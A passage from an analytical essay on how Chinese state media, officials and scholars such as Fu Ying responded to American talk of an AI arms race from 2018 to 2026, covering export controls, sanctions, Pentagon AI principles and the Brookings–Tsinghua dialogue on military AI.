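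A Xinhua writer argued that Americans were not used to being caught up with and reacted by either belittling China or demonising it. To show that Chinese companies were not copycats, the writer pointed to iFlytek, a speech recognition company whose Chinese–English translation machine had caused a stir at a Las Vegas trade show. iFlytek's software also led a Stanford University ranking for reading comprehension, ahead of Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, though it scored slightly below human readers.

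Xinhua replied to the demonisers that AI "is not a winner-take-all game", that is, a contest in which a small lead brings almost the whole prize. It reasoned that AI systems need a continuous flow of data, and that the field is open source and gets stronger as more players join.

The point about data can also support the opposite conclusion. A company with more users collects more data, builds a better product and attracts still more users, which is a common explanation of why some digital markets end up with one winner. Xinhua itself named China's 770 million internet users as the country's great advantage. Programmers can share code with everybody without losing anything, but companies and governments rarely treat data as something they can share so freely.

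The commentary's best evidence was a medical study published in the journal *Cell* the week before. Researchers from the University of California San Diego and a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou had built an AI system to screen for eye diseases and pneumonia. Their data included thousands of chest X-rays from Guangzhou and about 200,000 eye scans from Beijing and Shanghai. Patients in both countries stood to benefit, so the study is a counterexample to the idea that one country's gain in AI must be the other's loss. SenseTime had also just become the first company to join a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how AI systems think.

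These examples would not have reassured someone worried about weapons, since a program that reads eye scans has little bearing on how an army might use AI. Xinhua did not mention military AI or the State Council's order to develop it. That omission is partly fair, because Eurasia Group had written mostly about science and commerce. On those subjects the two disagreed less than the commentary's tone suggests. Eurasia Group cared about who would lead and Xinhua about whether everyone could gain, and both could be right. In CB Insights' figure, for example, a country's share of world investment can grow only if the combined share of other countries shrinks, but start-ups everywhere can still raise more money in the same year.

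### From export controls to the American AI Initiative

On 19 November 2018 the US Commerce Department asked for public comment on possible export controls for 14 categories of emerging technology. Brown and Lim (2018) noted that AI featured prominently on the list and that many of the technologies had civilian uses. Xu Nanping, a vice minister of science and technology, replied at a symposium in Beijing that if the United States stopped exporting technology, China would "be forced to grow its edge at the medium-to-high end". The South China Morning Post's *Trump's technology export controls will not hold China back* reported that Xu also expected China to import more from Japan and Europe.

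Xu was talking about trade restrictions on many technologies, not an AI race. Still, the reply shows that an official could argue differently, by warning that American pressure would make China stronger rather than denying the rivalry or appealing to shared benefits.

Trump's executive order followed on 11 February 2019. The first Chinese reports were restrained. CGTN's *Trump signs AI initiative to ensure American leadership* (2019), a news item based on Xinhua's reporting, noted that the order promised to protect America's advantage against competitors and adversaries but named none. It criticised the order for offering "international engagement" instead of the cooperation that most AI researchers and businesses wanted. As evidence, it cited the order's call for other countries to open their markets to American AI and to develop the technology in line with American values and interests.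 The criticism was reasonable, because the order promised collaboration with partners and allies, and few people in Washington would have counted China as either.

A day later Liu Jianxi, writing in CGTN's opinion pages, was much angrier. Liu quoted American descriptions of the order, including a remark by Theresa Payton, a former White House technology official under George W. Bush, that "it's kind of a new arms race". Liu called such talk "a typical Cold War mentality". Liu wrote that China was using robots to raise productivity, improve its products and move its industries into more valuable work, and had no interest in hegemony. Liu compared AI to electricity, saying that it benefits every part of the world economy, so competition in it need not be zero-sum. Liu argued that Americans were alarmed because the United States, after decades as a superpower, could not accept the rise of others.

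The article was as much about the trade dispute as about AI. When it appeared, America's chief trade negotiators had just arrived in Beijing for another round of talks, and Liu ended by urging the United States to abandon its "unfair practices" towards China. Liu also wrote that China welcomed American AI development and was very willing to cooperate on it.

The Global Times reported the same order under the headline "US hastens AI arms race". Liu had treated the arms race as an American exaggeration, but in this headline the newspaper treated it as a fact and blamed the United States for speeding it up. The report quoted Jin Canrong, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, who welcomed the competition. In an editorial, the newspaper said that China would not overtake the United States soon.

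These views are compatible, since a country can be behind, blame its rival for making the contest more dangerous, and still expect to benefit from competing. The editorial's modest forecast matched what Tan Tieniu had told China's legislators the previous October, so it was not meant only to reassure foreigners. The Global Times has too little authority for any of this to count as policy. But its headline and Liu's article show that there was no single approved answer in February 2019, since one state-run outlet used the term "arms race" in the same month that another condemned it.

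### How CSET searched the Chinese web

CSET's review is the best record of Chinese reactions in the autumn of 2019. Between 14 November 2019 and 27 January 2020, its researchers searched for Chinese keywords on Google, the Chinese search engine Baidu, and WeChat, a messaging app on which newspapers, companies and commentators publish articles through public accounts.

The method is useful for finding examples but is a poor measure of opinion. CSET did not give its search terms or the number of articles it found, so nobody can repeat the search or work out how common a view was. The researchers started more than five weeks after the sanctions, and authors or censors could have removed articles by then. They looked for reactions to three American moves and would have missed discussion of AI competition that mentioned none of them. CSET reported no editorials on the interim report in official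 Party outlets, meaning only that its researchers had not come across any.

### The sanctions of October 2019

On 7 October, Washington sanctioned 28 organisations, most of them government bodies in Xinjiang. DW's *US blacklists 28 Chinese firms over Xinjiang 'rights abuses'* reported that eight were companies, including the surveillance firm Hikvision.

The American measure was about the persecution of Uighurs, and the Foreign Ministry's reply the next day addressed Xinjiang, not the claim of an AI race. In Xinhua's *China urges US to stop interfering in internal affairs* (2019), the spokesman Geng Shuang called the region's affairs "purely China's internal affairs". CSET recorded his denial that there were any human rights issues there, and the accusation that Washington was "manufacturing an excuse" to interfere. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference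 on October 9, 2019*, the ministry told reporters that it had protested formally, and it again described the American case as a cover.

Analysts quoted in China Daily's *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed* did connect the sanctions with AI, expecting them to hurt the blacklisted companies' American suppliers and hamper global cooperation on the technology. The companies mostly played down the damage. Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chairman, had told Xinhua early in 2018 that AI "requires global cooperation". In a letter to staff dated 9 October 2019, which soon spread online, he wrote that "no power can stop us" and cited the company's growth and its independent intellectual property. Meiya Pico, a data recovery firm, told investors that it could easily replace its foreign parts and made less than 1 per cent of its revenue abroad. Three months later a Hikvision executive conceded that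 its American sales would keep shrinking, but said its supply chain was largely unaffected.

Commentators with less at stake sounded more worried than the sanctioned companies, which had reason to appear calm. On 9 October the WeChat account of Securities Times, a financial newspaper owned by the People's Daily, published an article saying that Hikvision could find new suppliers for its simpler, cheaper devices. The article said that Hikvision's advanced devices, and those of China's AI start-ups, needed imported chips such as field-programmable gate arrays, which engineers can reconfigure for a particular task after manufacture. It also warned that many Chinese companies had built their algorithms on American ones, which Washington might restrict next. It concluded that China had "only one way to go", which was to develop its own advanced AI chips.

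Tie Liu, a technology commentator, reached the same conclusion that day. Chinese AI companies relied on the American firm Nvidia's chips, which were better than Chinese ones. Liu expected the sanctions to "force" them to buy Chinese chips, which would help the domestic industry after a "very painful" adjustment. This reasoning matches Xu Nanping's from the year before and fits Xi's call to keep core technologies in Chinese hands. It also implies that the cooperation Xinhua had praised in 2018 was a weakness as well as a benefit, because companies that depend on foreign partners can lose them suddenly.

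### Li Zheng and the Pentagon's ethics principles

The Defense Innovation Board recommended on 31 October that the Pentagon's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CSET found few Chinese comments on these principles, and most were hostile.

Li Zheng, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argued in the Beijing News that none of the five principles restricted lethal uses of AI. Li thought the principles "appear strict" but were meant to coax the American public into accepting an army equipped with AI. Li concluded that Washington had "entirely abandoned" the principle of "AI demilitarization", and contrasted this with Chinese and European Union opposition to the "militarization of AI".

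Li was right that the board did not rule out lethal weapons, but "abandoned" wrongly suggests that the United States had once accepted demilitarisation. The Pentagon had been spending openly on AI for years, and American diplomats had rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons in April 2018. The board was also only an advisory body, so the principles were not yet American policy when Li's article appeared.

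The comparison with China is weaker still. China's proposal in Geneva would have banned almost nothing, and its cabinet had ordered officials to help build military AI. Brookings' *"AI weapons" in China's military innovation* described significant Chinese investment in robotics, swarms and other military uses of AI. In February 2019 Gregory Allen wrote that most of China's leaders considered growing military use of AI inevitable and were "aggressively pursuing it". Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) quoted this judgement that November. By then Allen worked for the Pentagon's AI centre and was hardly neutral, but the Chinese documents support his judgement. European governments also disagreed with one another, since France had opposed new treaty negotiations.

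One of the board's principles resembled China's proposal. A "governable" system is one that people or an automatic safeguard can shut down if it starts to behave in unintended ways. That would exclude weapons that nobody could stop, the sort China had offered to give up. Li could have welcomed the overlap, or at least pointed out that the board's principles were not legally binding.

Yang Yuze, the Changjiang Daily columnist, made the better ethical argument. Yang described the principles as "false ethics" because several international statements had called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, and because the board had considered the weapons' relationship with American personnel but given "virtually no consideration" to the people they would be aimed at. Showing that a machine is reliable for its operator does not settle whether it should be allowed to kill someone. The objection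 would apply equally to Chinese weapons, which Yang did not discuss.

Two state-run technology institutes published long Chinese summaries of the principles on WeChat without judging them. One belonged to the industry ministry and the other to China Electronics Technology Group, the defence company that had been testing drone swarms. CSET took the summaries as a sign that policymakers may have been paying attention. This seems plausible, because engineers who design military software would have wanted to know what the Pentagon expected of its own.

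### "Not entirely unjustified"

In articles on the interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Chinese commercial media were more willing than state media to concede that Americans had reason to worry.

Forward Business Intelligence, a private research and news company in Shenzhen, mocked American officials at the commission's conference on 5 November for being "nervous" about a Chinese kindergarten textbook on AI. It criticised their "alarmist rhetoric", but conceded that American fears about AI were "not entirely unjustified". The concession concerned China's strength rather than its intentions. The writer was proud of Chinese progress and so had little reason to deny what alarmed Washington. State media writing for foreigners had the harder task of celebrating the same progress while insisting that it was no cause for concern.

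Mark Esper, the US defense secretary, also warned in a speech that same day that China's surveillance software and networks could help it develop AI, Defense One reported. The eight companies on the October list were the kind of firms he meant.

TMTPost, a technology site popular with young readers, interviewed the commission's leaders, Robert Work and former Google head Eric Schmidt. The interviewer asked whether American companies were turning away from the Pentagon, as Google had in 2018 when it withdrew from Project Maven, which aimed to help military drones recognise objects. Work said they were not. CSET noted in its newsletter that Kent Walker, a Google executive, was meanwhile saying that the company was eager to work more closely with the Defense Department.

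The interviewer also compared the $150 billion that China's government would supposedly invest to lead the world in AI by 2030 with the less than $1 billion in the 2020 American federal budget for non-defence AI research. The comparison is badly flawed because the $150 billion almost certainly comes from the State Council's 2030 target for the size of the core AI industry, which is a target for companies' output rather than government spending. The American figure covers only one year of public research money and leaves out the Pentagon, the largest government investor. Such figures made a Chinese victory look more likely than it was, and Chinese sites could spread them as easily as American ones.

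Duowei News, a Beijing-based portal for Chinese readers abroad, argued that Trump's supporters came from traditional industries that did not understand AI, that partisanship slowed every American decision, and that giants such as Google and Facebook drew investment away from more innovative start-ups. It listed China's strengths as the government's "foresight and boldness", the size of the market, the supply of data and the number of data engineers, but admitted that China's AI chip industry "lags significantly behind" America's. Forward treated this gap as less serious, quoting the head of Dahua, a sanctioned surveillance company, who claimed to import only about a tenth of its components from North America and to have enough irreplaceable parts in stock for more than a year.

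Both sites described a contest and counted each country's advantages in it, using the race framing that Xinhua had rejected in 2018.

### Double standards, mutual benefit and absolute security

Of the three arguments that recur in these articles, the charge of double standards is the easiest to check. Liu Jianxi wrote that Washington had spent years attacking the state's role in China's economy and was now using the "full resources of the federal government" to promote its own AI. The phrase overstates the initiative, which provided no new money and only told agencies to "prioritize" AI within their existing budgets. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding* observed that the initiative also lacked long-term milestones, unlike China's strategy. Meyer and Murray (2019), in *Border Agreement, Nissan Forecast, China Talks*, noted how few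 details it gave. Liu almost certainly knew about the lack of money, having quoted an NBC News headline that said the order "lacks funding".

Even so, Liu could point to an inconsistency. Directing public money to a favoured technology is a form of industrial policy, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described the initiative as directing federal resources towards AI. But American objections to China went beyond research funding and included weak protection of intellectual property. Liu also accused Washington of trampling on market rules by restricting technology exports. The United States had imposed restrictions on particular Chinese companies, but the broad controls that listed AI were still a proposal in February 2019.

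The mutual-benefit argument is the strongest of the three for civilian research, and some prominent Americans accepted part of it. Schmidt and Work opposed ending all exchanges of technology and talent with China. Duowei argued that limiting American companies' business with China would harm American research, and so national security, more than any plot by "overseas hostile forces". An American official could test this claim and might accept it.

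The argument for cooperation leaves out that two countries can both gain from working together but gain unequally, which matters to countries that might one day fight each other. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, America's most senior military officer, complained that American companies working with China on AI would help its government control its own people and "enable the Chinese military to take advantage" of American technology. Google denied working with the Chinese military, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. Not every joint project necessarily carried the danger Dunford described. A study of pneumonia X-rays, for example, is unlikely to lead to weapons. But official Chinese policy was to move civilian AI into defence, and neither Xinhua nor CGTN mentioned this when explaining why Americans should welcome cooperation.

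Chinese critics also often accuse the United States of seeking "absolute security", meaning protection from every possible rival even if that makes everyone else less safe. Liu argued that America was always alert to any challenge to its dominance and would not accept that "an absolute advantage is impossible in the multipolar world". The charge describes one half of a security dilemma quite well. The order's demand for a plan to protect America's technological advantage and the long list of technologies in the November 2018 notice would both have looked threatening to Beijing, whatever Washington intended.

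But a government bent on absolute advantage would probably have moved faster and spent more. In December 2019, more than a year after the notice, the Commerce Department was still finishing five narrower rules on products such as quantum computers and 3D printers, as China Daily reported. Liu also left out the other half of the dilemma, which was how China's ambitions looked to Americans. The article opens by describing China's plan to become a "pre-eminent" AI country, and later denies that China's progress has anything to do with hegemony. The two are different, but an American who read that China meant to hold the commanding heights of AI could not be sure that it wanted only pre-eminence.

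### Questions to the Foreign Ministry

The Foreign Ministry's briefings would be a better guide to official policy than any of these articles if reporters had asked about an AI race and the spokespeople had answered. No reporter asked about one on 12 February 2019, the day after Trump signed the order. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2019*, the ministry's transcript, contains two answers that could be mistaken for replies on AI. Hua urged countries to discard their "zero-sum game mindset" in response to a question about American pressure on Hungary over the telecoms company Huawei. Hua also said that China opposed an arms race in outer space, after an American intelligence report on Chinese and Russian space weapons.

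Reporters did not raise AI at two briefings in November either. On the day after the interim report came out, they asked Geng Shuang about Iran, trade, climate change and nuclear arms control. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2019* records China's refusal to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals were far larger than its own. The next day, after Esper's speech, the subjects in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on November 6, 2019* included Cuba, Canadian meat and Xinjiang. The three briefings show that the American moves did not automatically produce an official Chinese answer on AI, but the ministry gives briefings on most working days, so the question may have come up at another one in 2019.

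In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Remarks on August 8, 2019*, Hua attributed American criticism to "the Cold-War mentality and zero-sum game mindset". She was responding to Esper's criticism of China's military activity and economic policy in Asia, which did not concern AI. CGTN's writers applied the same words to AI, but these were a stock rebuke, and their use does not show that the Foreign Ministry had considered the claim of an AI arms race.

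The nearest thing to an official statement came on 16 December 2019, when the foreign minister, Wang Yi, addressed Asian and European ministers in Madrid. According to China's Foreign Ministry (2019), Wang opposed "technology blockade and digital hegemony" and warned against a technological divide. He named AI, 5G and biotechnology as vital to the world economy and asked governments to treat foreign companies fairly. His remarks concerned trade and technology, with AI as one example, and did not address weapons or whether there was a race.

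Official statements on AI became more direct later. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) expressed particular concern about how military AI could affect strategic security, rules and ethics. In March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the American armed forces were using AI without restriction. He warned against leaving decisions about life and death to algorithms, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026). Li Zheng and Yang Yuze had made a similar complaint as individuals in 2019.

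On 5 June 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, asked the Foreign Ministry about Western reports that AI had become a contest between China and the United States, adding that many people wanted more cooperation. The spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should not be "owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*). The question led so neatly to this answer that the ministry probably wanted the chance to give it.

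## Fu Ying's case for cooperation between China and the United States

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who thought foreigners had misread the AIDP, became the best-known Chinese advocate of cooperation with the United States on AI and security. From 2018 she gave foreign audiences an answer close to the one Mao Ning gave CCTV in June 2026. State media mostly asserted that cooperation would benefit everyone, while Fu gave reasons that an American could examine. From October 2019 she also led talks with Americans about military AI.

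### How close she was to the government

Fu had been ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain. She chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress in 2017, when she gave the dinner speech *Peace and Sharing Makes the World a Better Place* at Tsinghua University's annual World Peace Forum. By July 2018 she was the committee's vice-chair, according to CNAS, though EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* still called her its chairperson. The committee does not make Chinese foreign policy, but as a serving official, Fu was unlikely to contradict that policy in a keynote speech.

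By July 2019 Fu Ying also chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua, and she made most of her later statements as its head. By 2025 she was listed as the center's founding chair, and her government and legislative posts were listed as former positions.

Fu's statements in her university role did not bind the government. But she often spoke for the whole country, with phrases such as "for China, the preferred future is", and she ended her main speech on the subject with a line from Xi about sharing the achievements of AI. Americans could reasonably treat her words as something Beijing was content for them to hear, though not as a promise.

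### A shared threat and a "race of two giants"

In a keynote on 15 July 2018, while the World Peace Forum was under way, Fu said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI posed a threat to mankind. "We believe that we should cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI," she said. Gregory Allen heard similar fears from Chinese diplomats and PLA scholars in private meetings.

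Fu also said that China wanted a leading role in creating the norms. Lora Saalman, a researcher who spoke on three AI panels at the conference, likewise thought China's work on "Artificial Intelligence Principles" showed that it meant to shape the technology and its norms both at home and abroad.

At the same forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua presented the university's study of China's AI sector. CNAS quotes the study's finding that China had reached the top echelon in technology and applications and was "in a race of 'two giants' with the U.S." The study ranked China first in the world in AI papers, highly cited papers, patents and venture capital, and second in the number of AI companies and the size of its talent pool.

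Most of these rankings measure quantity. The citation ranking that Tan Tieniu gave China's legislators three months later was much less flattering. The rankings are compatible because a country that publishes very many papers can lead in the number of highly cited papers and still have a modest average citation count. The Tsinghua study also reported that China was weak in hardware and algorithms and lacked top-tier talent.

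Xue described a scientific and commercial race, while Fu was worried about security, so they did not strictly contradict each other. But the study undermined the usual Chinese complaint about the word "race". A Xinhua writer had told Americans in March that AI was not a winner-take-all game, yet in July one of China's leading universities told an international audience that China was in a race with the United States and presented this as an achievement.

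### The 2019 paper and the six principles

Fu set out her views on security more fully in a 2019 paper, which her centre lists in English as *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020). According to the centre's one-sentence summary, AI will affect the international order through the "international configuration" and norms. "Configuration" is a common translation of a Chinese term for the distribution of power among states.

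Fu accepted that superiority in AI could become overwhelming on the battlefield. Her view did not depend on AI surpassing human intelligence. The Stanley Center (2020) quotes her limiting the range of AI technologies under discussion, and later in 2019 she called super-intelligent AI "still a far reach for mankind".

PLA officers who hoped to leapfrog the United States similarly believed that AI superiority would be overwhelming on the battlefield. This belief makes an agreement between the two countries more valuable, because the losing side would have so much to fear. It also makes an agreement harder to reach, because a government that holds it has a strong reason to seek superiority and an equally strong reason to doubt that its rival will hold back.

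Not all the experts Fu invited to Beijing shared this belief. On 9 July 2019 she moderated a World Peace Forum session on AI, which CISS reported at length. Tom Stefanick of Brookings said there that AI was unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future. He expected no huge gap in military strength to develop as long as countries kept cooperating on basic research. If he was right, China and the United States had less to gain from racing and less to fear from losing, which would have supported Fu's case for cooperation better than her own estimate did. Saalman, who also spoke, thought AI could stabilize relations by improving early warning or destabilize them by encouraging arms races.

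Fu's Tsinghua centre proposed six principles for AI: well-being, security, sharing, peace, the rule of law and cooperation. The principle of peace bears most directly on an arms race. It has no equivalent in the eight principles that an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published in June 2019, which Fu also promoted abroad. Those eight are harmony, fairness, sharing, respect for privacy, controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance", meaning rules that change as the technology does. They were written for researchers and companies, and they do not rule out designing weapons.

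Fu told the July session that China "has been leading the world in this field", citing the ministry's principles and the Beijing AI Principles. Sun Maosong, a senior figure at Tsinghua's AI institute, was less eager, calling the discussion valuable but saying that nobody should make policies and norms prematurely. Participants also heard the results of a survey of young Chinese people, who worried more about AI's effects on jobs, consumption and personal data than about its military use. These young people put little pressure on the Chinese government to limit weapons.

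### The argument she put to Kissinger and Schmidt

Fu made her case most clearly on 21 November 2019, at the New Economy Forum in Beijing. She shared a panel with Eric Schmidt and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who had asked to take part. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had sent Congress its interim report less than three weeks earlier, so Fu was speaking to one of the people shaping the American response to China.

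The argument, as Fu (2019), in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, published it, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI brings dangers that affect everyone, and the two leading countries have a greater duty to deal with them.
2. Neither China nor the United States can monopolise technological progress.
3. In AI, the two countries depend on each other.
4. If they let zero-sum thinking dominate their relations, both will therefore suffer.

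She concluded that they should work together on compatible ethical norms and industrial rules.

The claim about shared danger covers two different problems. An AI system that fails, or that a terrorist misuses, can threaten both countries, so each has a selfish reason to help the other prevent it. When the danger is the other country's weapons, cooperation means accepting limits on one's own. Fu answered this second problem by pointing to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises that threatened "doom for mankind" before they agreed on some self-restraint. She asked whether China and the United States needed bigger crises to find the right path.

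The comparison helps her up to a point, since bitter rivals did manage to limit their weapons, but those rivals could count missiles. At the 2018 forum a PLA scholar told Gregory Allen privately that AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily". Kissinger and Schmidt later made a similar objection in *The Age of AI*, written with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu summarised their point that weapons factories leave traces, whereas people can develop an AI program on any networked computer. She complained that the book did not always offer concrete solutions, but her essay did not explain how the two governments could check each other's military software either.

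The claim that neither country can monopolise AI is hard to dispute, given how openly researchers published their work in 2019. But a country can gain a military advantage without a monopoly if its lead lasts long enough to matter, and Fu implied in her own paper that such a lead might be decisive.

Fu argued that the two countries depended on each other, noting that Chinese and American researchers had written about 4,000 AI papers together between 2013 and 2017. The United States had the better chips and universities, while China had the largest market of users, which let companies test and improve their algorithms faster. Allen gave another example in his CNAS paper. The Chinese company DJI had 74 per cent of the world market for consumer drones, yet it wrote all its flight software in Palo Alto, California, and nearly 35 per cent of the value of its parts came from the United States.

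But the dependence was unequal. Washington could stop chip sales to a company by putting it on a list, as it had done to eight Chinese companies the month before. China had no comparable hold over American AI companies. By blocking Google's search engine and Facebook, it was already keeping two of the largest out of much of the market that Fu described as China's contribution. Xi had also told the Politburo that China should keep core AI technologies in its own hands. Both governments were trying to reduce the dependence that Fu counted on to restrain them.

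The conclusion about zero-sum policy is still plausible. Fu thought that forced separation would push China to find other partners or develop its own technology, and would weaken American companies. Xu Nanping had warned of the same effects from export controls a year earlier. But even if both countries would lose from an all-out contest, neither would necessarily gain by holding back alone. This is the central difficulty in a security dilemma, and appeals to common interest can help only if each side has some reason to believe that the other will hold back too.

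Fu accepted competition but rejected strategic rivalry, which she blamed on the United States. In the English text she said that nobody could deny that competition in science and industry "is not abnormal". The Chinese version from her own notes is plainer and a little stronger, saying that such competition is hard to avoid (*zai suo nan mian*). Neither text mentions China's military plans. As evidence of China's responsibility, she cited the eight principles, 20 pilot zones by 2023, and legal protection for personal data and for children online. These are all civilian measures, and they would not have reassured anyone who had heard Zeng Yi speak at the Xiangshan Forum.

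She asked China to change only how it communicates with foreigners. A shorter version of the speech appeared under the headline *Why The US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology* (2020), which put the responsibility for the next step on the United States.

Kissinger's reply, as Fu later recalled it, was that the basic question was whether the two countries were entering a truly adversarial relationship. If they diverged, he warned, they would compete across the entire world and divide it. She also remembered telling him that if countries turned their most capable AI on one another, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". This vivid line comes from an article of February 2025. It is not in the published versions of her 2019 remarks, where the danger is what countries might do to each other with technology. She may have said it in the discussion afterwards. By 2025,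 though, many more people were talking about losing control of AI, and memory may have sharpened the exchange. (The article also gives the conference a different name.)

On 17 December 2019 the website China-US Focus published Fu's remarks and a piece in a different tone by An Gang, an adjunct fellow at her centre, CISS. In *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn't*, An (2019) wrote that scholars of relations with the United States were cramming on the Cold War and on new technologies such as AI, and that this showed that "China is ready to face strategic competition".

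### The talks with Brookings

Fu had already begun to test her argument in practice. In October 2019 CISS and Brookings started a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, a format in which former officials and scholars talk without negotiating for their governments. Fu led the Chinese side. John Allen, the president of Brookings and a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, led the American side. (He is not Gregory Allen of CNAS.) The timing was unpromising because Washington imposed its sanctions on SenseTime, iFlytek and the others that same month.

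The two teams met in neutral countries. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, two private bodies, paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). After three rounds, Zheng, in *China-US relations*, reported for the South China Morning Post that they had discussed:

- which targets and which data should be off limits for AI weapons;
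- how to regulate these weapons in line with international law;
- how people should oversee military systems that use AI.

These questions were narrower than those in Fu's speeches and more useful to a military planner. In 2018 Fu had wanted to prevent the threat of AI, but she now told a forum at Tsinghua that experts considered the "weaponisation" of AI inevitable, so countries needed to find a suitable way to govern it. She wanted an inclusive international committee to work out norms and called this "very necessary and urgent". She no longer hoped to keep AI out of weapons altogether. Zeng Yi had also called military AI inevitable, but Fu drew a different conclusion from it.

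The dialogue continued after its American founder stopped leading it, and by January 2025 Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, headed the American delegation. He introduced a public discussion of its work at Brookings (2025), and China Daily reported that the two sides had by then held 11 rounds. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026. CISS (2026) listed the subjects as the meaning of "loss of control", ways of ranking AI risks, misuse by non-state groups, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. The teams met again in Geneva in June, where CISS also took part in United Nations consultations on military AI.

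The published results of more than six years of meetings are modest. Each side has released reports on the project and three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Agreeing on terminology is still useful, because officials cannot write a rule together if they do not know what the other side means by the words it uses. Official Chinese terms such as *anquan* and "controllable" have more than one meaning, and governments in Geneva could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

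Fu's essay describes the norms the scholars were working on, which included building the laws of war into AI weapons and forbidding the use of such weapons against nuclear power stations and large dams. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined and the United States has not, already restricts attacks on these targets. Even so, a list of forbidden targets would limit weapons that both countries meant to build, and China's April 2018 proposal had avoided such limits.

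The American participants do not claim much more than this, even though they have a stake in the dialogue. In the podcast *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former US official, told his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass that the talks rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He thought they were valuable because they let people try out ideas that governments could later deny. Hass called progress "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances.

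Official talks have been rarer. The two governments held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun Chenghao of CISS called it a "cautious but meaningful step", while Hass thought it "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should always keep control of nuclear weapons. The scholars had been discussing human oversight of weapons for five years by then, but this does not prove that they influenced the agreement. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI. Hass thought the two leaders would want some progress before meeting again in September, and that it was most likely on cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure.

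### Whether cooperation is still possible

Fu had become much gloomier by 2025. After attending the AI summit in Paris that February, she described two lines on a graph, one for technology rising steeply and one for US–China relations falling. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) wrote that the meeting of these lines "should never have happened", but that people had come to see it as almost inevitable. "Realistically, few can see much promise," she admitted. She now counted geopolitical interference as a danger to AI safety, alongside the risks of today's applications and those of future systems.

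She still argued that the two countries complemented each other, but she described their strengths differently. In 2019 she had said that America supplied the chips and universities and China the users. By 2025 she said that American companies led in the "virtual world" of the most advanced AI, while China led in the "real world" through its factories and wide use of the technology. She thought combining these strengths would be the best path to safe AI. This is a weaker kind of dependence, because a country that invents and one that manufactures can both gain from trade, but each can also try to learn the other's skill, as both were doing.

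Fu also defended open-source AI, which most Chinese companies favoured. Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI researcher, told the same panel that bad actors could misuse it, though he conceded that openness made faults easier to find. Fu replied that the secrecy of some large companies' models worried her more. Scientists within each country disagree about the safety of open-source AI, so the dispute did not follow the usual division between China and the United States.

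By 2025, Fu Ying's account of who was to blame had become more one-sided. In 2019 she had at least advised Beijing to explain itself better. In 2025 she wrote of "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" and said China was relatively calm about cooperation. The version of her Paris remarks that her centre published, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, also made cooperation conditional on each country respecting the other's "core interests", an official phrase that covers China's claim to Taiwan. An American government could discuss AI accidents without settling the dispute over Taiwan, and would probably refuse to link the two.

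In Paris, Fu Ying told French journalists that China was focusing on domestic development and needed peace and stability abroad, as China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025) reported. This is a more persuasive reason for cooperation than an appeal to mankind because it explains what China would gain.

In her essay on Kissinger's book, Fu mentioned a Chinese safety framework of September 2025 and wrote that the American government had shown little willingness to discuss AI governance with China. She repeated, almost word for word, her 2019 claim that neither country could monopolise technological progress. She added that Chinese and American researchers had written more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other pair of countries. That period ended before the American chip controls of October 2022, so the figure is weak evidence of how much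 of the partnership had survived. Her centre's talks with Brookings are better evidence, since the two were still meeting eight months after Trump and Xi agreed in Busan in 2025 to keep cooperating on AI. Fu conceded that the talks had been difficult but found their progress "encouraging".

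## Scholars and state institutes who warned of an arms race

In September 2018, two months after Fu Ying called for cooperation against the threat of AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a white paper on AI security. According to CNAS, CAICT went further than Fu and urged the government to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries". Over the next fifteen months, scholars at Chinese universities, a military university and an arms control association wrote about the same danger. These writers thought an arms race was likely or had already begun, whereas state media mostly treated talk of one as an American exaggeration.

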